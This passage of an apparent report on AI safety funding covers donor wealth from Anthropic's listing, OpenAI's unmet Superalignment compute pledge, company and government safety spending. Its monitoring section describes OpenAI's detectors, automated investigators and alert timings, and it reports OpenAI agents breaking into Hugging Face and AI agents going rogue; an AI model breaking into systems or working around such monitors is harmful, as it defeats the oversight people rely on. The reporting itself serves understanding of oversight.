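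The comparison isn't fair to Ransohoff, because the market leaves out a lot of giving. A gift to a donor-advised fund or a foundation doesn't count until a charity receives it, and the market's creator counts only donations that he can verify. One trader's median guess was that the true total would be $5 billion but the market would record only $500 million. Another trader warned against using the prices to make decisions. The prices also date from six months before the listing. They are weak evidence that some people who follow the subject expect much slower giving than Ransohoff does.

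### How one fall in AI shares would affect every pool

Anthropic's founders and staff own shares in the same company, so their wealth rises and falls together. OpenAI's value depends on many of the same expectations about AI revenue as Anthropic's, so Chuzeville's combined total for the two companies looks more diversified than it is.

If n equally large pools each have a standard deviation of σ, and any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). Four independent pools, each with a standard deviation of 60%, would have a combined standard deviation of 30%. If the correlation were 0.8, the combined figure would be 55%, so splitting the money four ways would barely reduce the risk.

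Prices in autumn 2026 suggest that the correlation is high when investors doubt AI in general. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that NVIDIA lost 47.5% of its value between 6 October and 20 November, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 17.9%. On 20 November, Anthropic's second day of trading, NVIDIA fell 14% and Anthropic fell too.

The values of OpenAI and Anthropic can also move in opposite directions. When the report about OpenAI's revenue came out on 4 December, shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, fell 12.2% and NVIDIA fell 7.8%, according to *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026). Anthropic rose 4.1% because investors thought it would gain from its rival's weakness. Investing in both therefore gives some protection if one takes customers from the other, but much less if customers reduce their total spending on AI.

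Existing donors are a little more independent. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from a fortune that began with Facebook, and shares in its parent company, Meta, fell only 0.3% on 4 December. But one day is very little evidence, and a long slump in technology shares would probably hurt Meta too.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for auditing AI will shrink just as the case for auditing it grows stronger. That would be true if a serious AI accident caused the fall, so organisations should worry most about falls of this kind. If shares fell because AI was improving more slowly than investors expected, the field would have less money but more time.

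### Should donors sell their Anthropic shares early?

The LessWrong author thinks that shareholders who plan to fund AI safety should sell most of their Anthropic shares as soon as they can. The author believes AI safety donors as a group own far too much of one company and could get similar returns elsewhere. Money may also be worth more to the field if Anthropic fails, because other donors would then have less to give.

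A simplified example shows why the second point matters. Suppose $100 million of shares is equally likely to triple or to lose 80% of its value, for an average of $160 million. Selling and reinvesting would give a guaranteed $120 million. If every doubling of the field's money does the same amount of good, holding the shares is worth only as much as a guaranteed $77 million (100 × √(3 × 0.2)), so selling is better despite the lower average. A small donor could normally ignore this because one donor's gains or losses hardly change the field's total, but when many donors hold the same shares, they all gain or lose together.

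The author's claim about returns is harder to defend. The author expects the average AI investment to grow 15-fold as a share of world wealth by the time superintelligence arrives, and Anthropic's shares to grow about 25-fold. By these figures, a donor who swapped Anthropic shares for a typical AI fund should expect to end up with less money than one who kept them. To do better, the donor would have to invest unusually well or use borrowed money, and the author guesses that doing both could produce 400-fold growth. Critics replied that borrowing can wipe out an investor whose predictions are only slightly wrong, and that the best funds couldn't take tens of billions of dollars without lowering their returns. Moving from Anthropic to other AI companies would also do little to protect AI safety funding from a general fall in AI shares.

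Donors who want to keep their shares can argue that anyone who sold at the late-November low missed a 70% rise within about two weeks. Shares in AI companies would also be worth most if AI advanced very quickly, which is when some donors would most want to spend. An argument for selling is that the financial data firm PitchBook estimated a fair price of $79 a share. The National also reports that PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast, as insiders become free to sell.

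The founders have barely begun to diversify. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that together they sold more than 23 million shares in the listing, only about 1.4% of their stake. The lock-up prevents them from selling much more for now.

Donors can pay less tax if they diversify after donating rather than before. As Berger points out in the Asterisk discussion, American donors can give away shares that have risen in value without paying capital gains tax on them. An employee who has already decided to give could move shares into a donor-advised fund (DAF) and have it sell them at once, even before choosing a charity. That would protect the gift from a fall in the share price, but the money could still stay in the DAF for years.

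A grantee can ask how much of a promised grant is already in cash and base its hiring on that amount, since it can't control when its donors sell their assets.

### The record of large giving pledges

Sceptics argue that rich people who promise to give away their fortunes usually do so slowly, if at all. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly, who says the very rich normally give about 1.2% of their assets a year. It also cites the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think of almost no major billionaires besides MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney who had consistently spent at least 10% of their fortunes a year.

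Counting kept and broken pledges would only partly settle the matter, because most pledges have no deadline. The yearly rate of giving is more useful to someone planning a budget. If the value of the shares stays constant, a founder who gives away 1.2% of the remaining shares each year will take about 133 years to reach the promised 80%. Reaching it would take 31 years at 5% a year and 15 years at 10%. At the usual rate among the very rich, the founders would not fulfil their pledge within their lifetimes, and even at Ransohoff's rate they would not fulfil it before the 2040s.

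The best reply is that this group differs from earlier donors. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who is often critical of large-scale philanthropy, argued in the Asterisk discussion that if AI is going to bring abundance within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes will need charity afterwards, so people who believe this have a strong reason to give now. More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have also promised at least 10% of their income to charity through Giving What We Can, according to Dagens PS.

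The employees' pledges are also more credible than the founders' because the company match rewards staff for giving shares away permanently. The shares go into donor-advised funds (DAFs), which have had fairly high payout rates in the past. Berger's impression is that DAFs pay out around 20% a year. Reich accepts 15% to 20% but objects that providers don't publish figures for individual accounts. Some donors empty their accounts within a few years, while others leave the money there for life.

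AI safety's largest donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, show that donors can give quickly but can take years to reach that pace. Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014, according to TNW. At Coefficient's 2026 pace, Moskovitz and Tuna are giving away 8% to 10% of their fortune a year. Reaching that rate took them more than a decade and a specialist staff, which the new donors don't have.

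A cautious planner could assume an annual giving rate of 1% to 2% for the founders' wealth until they start making large gifts, and closer to 10% for money already in employees' donor-advised funds.

### Other causes and other kinds of AI safety work

Donors who give quickly may still give to causes other than AI safety. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the philosopher Peter Singer calls the new wealth a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. Berger puts the 2025 cuts to US foreign aid alone at roughly $40 billion a year, as much as Ransohoff expects from the whole wave of new wealth.

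If donors pay out quickly, even a small share of the money would greatly increase AI safety funding. At the listing price, the three pools hold about $503 billion. A 10% payout would be $50 billion a year, and 3% of that would roughly double the $1.6 billion that donors give AI safety in 2026. A 1.2% payout would be only $6 billion a year, and the same increase would take more than a quarter of it. Berger expects AI safety to be one of the areas where giving grows fastest. He leads an organisation that hopes to advise some of these donors, but he expects them to defer to groups like his well under half the time.

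Some critics inside the field, such as Transformer, expect Anthropic's shareholders to fund inoffensive technical research rather than efforts to slow AI down. People who became rich by building advanced AI are likely to be more optimistic about making it safe than people who want to stop it, and may choose grants accordingly.

Defenders of Anthropic's leaders reply that the company has publicly supported having the option to slow or pause. It says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and it has promised research into how such an agreement could work. The critics answer that Anthropic has kept racing and that its leaders have done little to persuade the public or governments to stop the race. Both sides are predicting grants that nobody has made yet. The critics' prediction seems more likely for most of the money, but there will probably be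 exceptions among thousands of donors.

The 7% estimate counts only money that the LessWrong author thinks donors will spend well, so its meaning depends on this disagreement. Someone who values only efforts to slow AI would have to use a much lower percentage. If donors set aside a tenth of the $105 billion for such efforts and paid out 5% of that share each year, the efforts would receive about $525 million annually, roughly eight times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all its grantees in its main 2026 round.

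## Checking what AI companies promise for safety staff and computing power

Donors can pay researchers' salaries, but AI companies control the most advanced models and many of the chips needed to study them. Some safety research depends on both. For example, a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour needs access to the model itself, and testing the detector on a large model takes a lot of expensive computing time.

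The companies also employ a good part of the field, including about 15% of the technical staff on McAleese's 2025 list. Forecasters who project only philanthropic money will miss these people, but if they rely on company announcements without checking them, they may count staff and computing power that never arrive.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In the subtitle of its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort", which most readers took to mean the team. But in the body it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment,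 and said it expected many teams to contribute.

This was a large promise for its time. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The New Yorker later put the promise's potential value at more than $1 billion. Spread over four years, that is more than $250 million a year, over twice the $111 million in AI safety grants that McAleese counted for 2024.

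OpenAI's pledge was for 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", which means the compute it had in July 2023, perhaps including chips it had ordered but not yet received. Many people understood the pledge as 20% of all OpenAI's computing power. In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), five US senators asked the company whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research.

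A fixed amount of computing power soon becomes a small share of a growing total. If a company's computing power grows by a factor of g each year, a share p of today's total is p/gⁿ of the total after n years. If it triples every year, 20% of today's total is 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

The timing was unclear as well. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. With computing power tripling every year, these readings give very different totals:

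| Reading of the pledge | Four-year total, in years of July 2023 compute | Share of all compute used in the four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 14.6 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 0.8 | 1.1% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount every year, or the same total delivered late | 0.2 | 0.3% |

The largest total is about 73 times the smallest.

### What the team received

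OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had to rely on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. Several sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and then lost his influence, and one said it had existed from the start.

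In The New Yorker's April 2026 account, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual resources at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work.

The reported 1% to 2% seems to fall short even if the promise meant 5% a year. If OpenAI's computing power was tripling each year, it averaged about 1.7 times the July 2023 level while the team existed, so the team would have had the equivalent of 1.7% to 3.3% of the July 2023 amount. OpenAI could still have planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, but the team no longer existed by then.

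Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some of The New Yorker's may have been the same people. But Leike said publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and the two accounts agree on the main point.

On 31 July 2024, OpenAI told the senators that it would continue to keep its pledge of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to NDTV (2024). In its defence, OpenAI wrote that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, but it gave no figure for the compute used so far.

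The original announcement partly supports this defence because it mentions contributions from many teams. But it also describes the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT, so ordinary product safety shouldn't count towards the 20%. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, she told him that the commitment had never been realistic. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI was upholding it.

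The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still say it has kept its word. If its computing power has tripled every year, 20% of the July 2023 amount is now less than 0.5% of the total. Providing that much would have greatly limited the company's other work in 2023 but would barely affect it today.

### Checking a promise

The dispute suggests five things to check before including a company's promise in a projection.

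1. **Share of what?** A share of each year's total grows with the company, while a share of today's amount quickly becomes negligible. The quality of the chips matters too, since an hour on an old chip buys less research than an hour on a new one.
2. **Over what period?** A four-year total with no yearly minimum lets the company leave everything to the last year, and researchers can't plan experiments around it.
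3. **For which purposes?** "Safety" can include research on future systems, filters on current products and protection against hackers. A company that can choose among them afterwards will find it easy to reach its target.
4. **Reported by whom?** Outsiders learned what the Superalignment team received only because people who feared for their jobs or their shares talked to journalists.
5. **With what consequence for breach?** OpenAI's announcement named none. The company suffered bad publicity and lost some researchers, but it kept the compute.

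A promise that would pass might read: "In each calendar year, at least 5% of our chip-hours, on chips of average quality or better, will go to research on the alignment of future models, and an outside auditor will publish the figure." If the company broke the promise, it could have to pay into an independent research fund. A planner could use such a promise directly in a forecasting model. With a promise like OpenAI's, it is safer to assume that safety teams will keep their current resources and not to count on more.

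It is hard to say how much to discount these promises. If the team had received 20% of the July 2023 amount throughout, its share of OpenAI's total computing power would have averaged about 12% under the tripling assumption. It reportedly got 1% to 2%, roughly a tenth of that. One case can't establish a typical discount, but it is a fair basis for a pessimistic scenario.

### Safety spending that comes from need

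Companies have a stronger reason to pay for safeguards that their own work depends on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a much wider monitoring system and estimated its compute use at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, which also happens during some kinds of training.

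The system first uses detectors that need little computing power to inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. These pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise should pause the activity. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which models above a certain capability use tools. For Astra, its most capable model at the time, the requirement also covers every other use that involves tools.

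The 20% is a share of the computing power used for monitored inference, not of the company's total. If monitored inference uses a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring uses about 2% of the total, and if it uses half, about 10%. OpenAI's post doesn't give the amount of inference, so outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer. The 20% figure also shouldn't be applied to customers' requests, because a company spokesperson said it reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

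This spending is probably more secure than the Superalignment team's budget was. Training runs covered by the rule can't go ahead without monitoring, so nobody has to defend the spending every quarter. It also rises automatically as OpenAI does more of the work the rule covers.

But OpenAI wrote the rule and could relax it. It also extended its monitoring only after the break-in and early signs of Astra's hacking ability. Before that, it mainly monitored the runs it considered riskiest and didn't cover all those that used tools. Such spending is therefore likely to jump after accidents rather than grow smoothly, and to go to dangers that have already harmed the company. The Superalignment team worked on systems that did not yet exist, so its compute had no comparable protection.

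Because of the same incident, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Delays like these can cost far more than a safety team's budget, but they don't appear in any count of safety staff or safety compute.

### Do safeguards count as safety research?

Whether to count computing power used for monitoring depends on what the projection is for. Monitoring reduces the risk from the models it covers, so it belongs in an estimate of how well companies protect themselves. But running a detector on twice as many tokens doesn't produce twice as much knowledge, so someone who wants to know whether other people will solve a neglected research problem by 2030 should leave most of that computing power out.

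Computing power can be counted as research if its benefit lasts after the computation stops. Designing a better detector counts because it produces a method that people can use on later models, perhaps at other companies. Running the detector doesn't count, because it protects one model only while the detector is running. Some cases fall in between. Monitoring, for instance, also produces records of real misbehaviour that alignment researchers could learn a lot from. OpenAI's division into monitoring, alignment and security is a reasonable start, and separate figures for the three would be much more useful than a total.

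If a company reports monitoring and safety research as one figure, the total can grow while the computing power for research stays flat. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 5 for monitoring and 1 for safety research. It then triples its computing power, keeping monitoring at 5% and research at 1 unit. Its safety compute rises from 6 units to 16, so it can truthfully announce that the total has more than doubled, even though its safety researchers have no more computing power than before.

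Spending can also fall for good reasons. If OpenAI finds a way to monitor equally well with half the computing power, its safety compute will fall but its models will be no less safe. The share of risky activity a company monitors, and how much misbehaviour its monitors catch in tests, are therefore more informative about its safeguards than how much computing they use.

### Closed teams

In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. That job was different from the Superalignment team's, so a strict count of technical safety researchers might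 never have included Mission Alignment's employees.

A team's closure isn't enough to tell how much safety work has stopped, because its members may do the same work under another manager, move to product work, or leave for another safety organisation. Even if all seven members of the Mission Alignment team stopped working on safety, McAleese's total of 1,100 would fall by only 0.6%. Closing a central team may matter more for its effect on compute than on headcount. Kahn's sources said in the Superalignment case that safety researchers need someone senior enough to argue for their compute.

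Headcounts from different sources can also suggest changes that never happened. The Superalignment team alone had about 25 people in May 2024, while McAleese lists 15 safety FTEs for the whole of OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI may have lost safety researchers in between, since Kahn reports that at least six others had left various teams in the months before the closure. But McAleese's numbers for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are all an outsider's estimates, so a trend should not combine them with numbers from inside a company.

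Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. He takes this as a sign that profit now ranks above safety. The change may affect how easily anyone can hold the board to account, but the old wording did not guarantee safety researchers any staff or compute.

### Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

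Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to commit the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The company removed this commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. In the July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it justifies the removal by arguing that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

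The old commitment didn't promise any staff or money, but it probably affected both. A company that can't release its next model until certain protections are ready has a commercial reason to hire people to build them. Anthropic considers this "forcing function" a past success of the policy and hopes to recreate it with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. It will grade its progress against these goals, but says they are "not hard commitments".

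In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could make the goals firmer by committing to minimum staffing or investment for them. They think this would be fairly cheap and would make the company more accountable. One of Anthropic's plans for when its models can automate AI research is to "resource and complete" ambitious security projects, but the policy's entry for this plan gives no budget or number of staff.

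Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably after studying it. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause under the old one, partly because an escape clause let the company lower its protections if competitors didn't match them. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. The new policy left the protections already in place unchanged.

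thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that many now expect it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. That expectation is a sensible default for projecting any AI company's safety resources, even for someone who accepts Anthropic's reasons. A company will probably keep paying for safety work that its products need, but it can cut the rest when competition gets tougher.

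### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight that each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three.

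The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to the following deadlines, as listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment by each company |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
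| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to check than OpenAI's 2023 pledge. By early January anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But none of the five commitments sets a number of staff, a budget or an amount of compute, and a company could meet the first by renaming an existing team. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says only that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet.

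The quality of the audits is just as uncertain. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but her description of the gap is accurate.

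The board committees may also not be independent enough. When Ebrahim wrote about OpenAI's restructuring, all but one of the OpenAI Foundation's board members also sat on the board of the company the foundation is supposed to oversee.

A company that ignores the Accord faces no legal penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. The text leaves open whether the measures will later become law. The government's new AI task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

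The Accord could still add noticeably to the workforce. If each of the six companies hired ten new people for its internal team and each auditor assigned ten people to the job, that would add 120 FTEs, about 11% of McAleese's 2025 total. The auditors' 60 people alone would be about twice the staff he lists for METR, one of the largest independent evaluators. But if the companies reassign existing staff and the auditors recruit from METR and similar organisations, the field will hardly grow.

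## Reading government budgets for AI safety

A company can open or close a safety team within weeks. Governments usually move more slowly, because they plan spending years ahead and legislatures vote on it once a year. Public money also rises and falls for different reasons than AI fortunes do. An election can bring in ministers with other priorities, and an accident can lead a government to abandon its plan within months. A new government may keep an institute's budget but change its job, so a projection has to include both.

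### Plans, authorisations, appropriations and spending

News reports tend to use "funding" for government plans, authorisations, appropriations and actual spending alike. A plan is a government's statement of what it intends to spend, such as the budget request a US president sends to Congress. In the United States, an authorisation is a law that permits spending up to a certain sum, and an appropriation is the separate law that provides the money. Actual spending is what the agency has paid out by the end of the year.

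An authorisation does not itself provide any money, even though it sounds firmer than a donor's pledge. Spending plans can also change. The British science and technology department warns that the figures in its research plans are only a guide (DSIT, 2025). It wants to be able to move money between years and withdraw it from programmes that aren't delivering.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The institute tests advanced AI models, in many cases before their release, and studies their risks. In the June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, the government gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT's plan of October 2025 showed that this was a small annual cut, from £66 million in the financial year that ended in March 2026 to £60 million in each of the next four years. According to a footnote, the money was to "maintain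 current operations".

The cut is 9% in cash terms. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, a real-terms cut of 16%.

A year later the government changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. Neither the Treasury's description of this money nor techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a trade association's summary of the Budget, gives the years it covers. The institute's yearly budget therefore depends on an assumption:

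| Financial year | October 2025 plan | Extra spread over four years | Extra spread over three years | Extra spread over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | £60m | £90m | £60m | £60m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £90m | £100m | £120m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £90m | £100m | £120m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £90m | £100m | £60m |
| Total | £240m | £360m | £360m | £360m |

The total rises by 50% in every case. Three years seems the most natural reading, because the existing plan runs to 2029/30 and more than half of 2026/27 had passed when the Treasury made its announcement. On that reading, the institute's budget grows from £66 million to £100 million in four years, an average of about 11% a year, though all the growth comes in a single step.

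The period may be shorter, though the evidence is weak. The Treasury promised £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs, and techUK lists £23 million for a new AI Economics Institute. If both figures refer to the same funding, that part of the package lasts a little over two years. Spreading the £120 million over two years would double the AI Security Institute's budget, then halve it in 2029/30 unless a later Budget renewed the money. The institute would then be wise to spend much of the increase on computing and short contracts, since it might not be able to keep permanent staff.

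The increase followed a series of AI security problems. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had put governments under pressure to act. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The October 2025 plan gave no indication of these events or the increase.

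### The rest of the British package

The £120 million is part of a package of more than £415 million that techUK groups under AI security. Much of the rest falls outside AI safety work as defined here:

| Item | Amount | Is it AI safety work? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Yes |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Partly: it will use AI to detect biological threats |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65m | Mostly not, though it would limit the harm from an AI-assisted attack |
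| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70m | Mostly not: it uses AI to protect infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Mostly not: it uses AI for cyber defence |

Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. This clearly counts as AI safety work. A strict count would therefore include £160 million, about a third of the roughly £455 million total. A projection that used the headline total would overstate the new money for AI safety almost threefold.

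The biosecurity laboratory is the hardest item to classify. Most of its budget belongs in the count if it concentrates on attacks that advanced AI makes easier, but very little does if it mainly uses AI to spot natural outbreaks sooner. When the government announced the laboratory, it had not yet explained its remit and operations in any detail, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

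OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is twice the government's contribution, but the two amounts aren't comparable. The £200 million is a ceiling, and because the companies set the prices at which the laboratory uses up its credits, providing the service may cost them much less. The credits are also worth little until the laboratory has hired people who can use them. They belong with the companies' contributions of computing power, not in a total of public money.

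### The US centre's $10 million

The American counterpart is much smaller and has changed its name twice. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said dropping "safety" reflected a new focus on innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

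FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI's appropriation was $10 million for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the same as in each of the two previous years.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That ratio fits the old British plan of £60 million, which is about $80 million at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million). If the British budget rises to £100 million, it will be more than 13 times the American one.

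Some proposed American figures are much larger. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law in June 2026 that would authorise $100 million a year for the centre. Obernolte also sponsors a narrower bill that would give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year. He proposed raising that to $100 million as well, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

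| Type of figure | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation proposed in the draft Great American AI Act | $100 million a year | 2027 to 2029 |
| Authorisation in the bill that a House committee approved | $20 million a year | 2027 to 2032 |
| President's request | $27 million to $28 million | 2027 |
| Appropriation | Up to $10 million | 2026 |

Neither bill would by itself give the centre more money. Congress can fund the centre without an authorisation, and has done so every year. But a permanent legal basis would make it harder for a future administration to close the centre or rewrite its remit. In mid-September Congress was still stalled on AI legislation, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

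Sources differ even on the president's request for the centre. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, describes a $16 million expansion that would bring the centre's funding to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI posts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows an increase from $11 million to $28 million. The extra $1 million seems to be an adjustment to NIST's existing AI work, which the NIST slides count as part of the centre's increase.

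The starting figure is just as uncertain. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger centre, puts the 2026 budget at about $15 million. That includes money from a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Comparing $28 million with the $10 million appropriation gives growth of 180%, while comparing $27 million with IFP's $15 million gives 80%. The centre probably can't count on another loan of that size, because both chambers' bills would give the whole fund only $5 million for 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026).

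### How much would be enough?

IFP estimated what the centre would need to carry out the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gave it in July 2025. It grouped the tasks into four kinds of work and estimated the staff needed for each, at a cost of about $350,000 per technical employee, including overheads. The four kinds of work add up to $52 million, enough for about 150 people. Leadership, support staff, outside contracts and computing bring the total to $84 million a year. A limited version of the centre that could only run basic evaluations and write basic standards would cost $26 million, close to the president's request.

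The estimate is a reasonable cost for that list of tasks, and IFP consulted leading evaluation organisations to make it. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. This is less convincing, because the figure depends on what counts as the government budget. With total British public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion and US federal spending of roughly $7 trillion, it would be nearer $350 million.

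Even $84 million would add little to the field's total funding. The increase of $74 million over the current appropriation is less than 5% of the $1.6 billion that donors are giving AI safety nonprofits in 2026. But donors could not easily replace a government centre, because it can do some things that even a rich nonprofit can't, such as testing models using classified information about biological or nuclear weapons.

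### Will the centre get its increase?

Congress doesn't have to follow the request, and it has reason to reject the budget that contains the centre's increase. The president asked to cut NIST from $1,847 million in 2026 to $854 million. The 2026 total included more than $660 million for projects that members of Congress had added, but the request is still a 28% cut without those projects. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that Congress rejected similar cuts for 2026 and gave the centre up to $10 million.

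For 2027, the House committee's version would restore much of NIST's funding, but mainly for a manufacturing programme that the president wanted to end. NIST's laboratory programmes, whose account also funds the centre, would get $725 million, 14% less than in 2026 and slightly less than the president requested. IFP suggests that NIST could move money to the centre from its other research, but this will be harder if NIST is also cutting its laboratories.

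The Senate's proposal for NIST as a whole is $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which doesn't give a separate figure for the centre. As of mid-November, the chair had not announced whether or when the committee would meet to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

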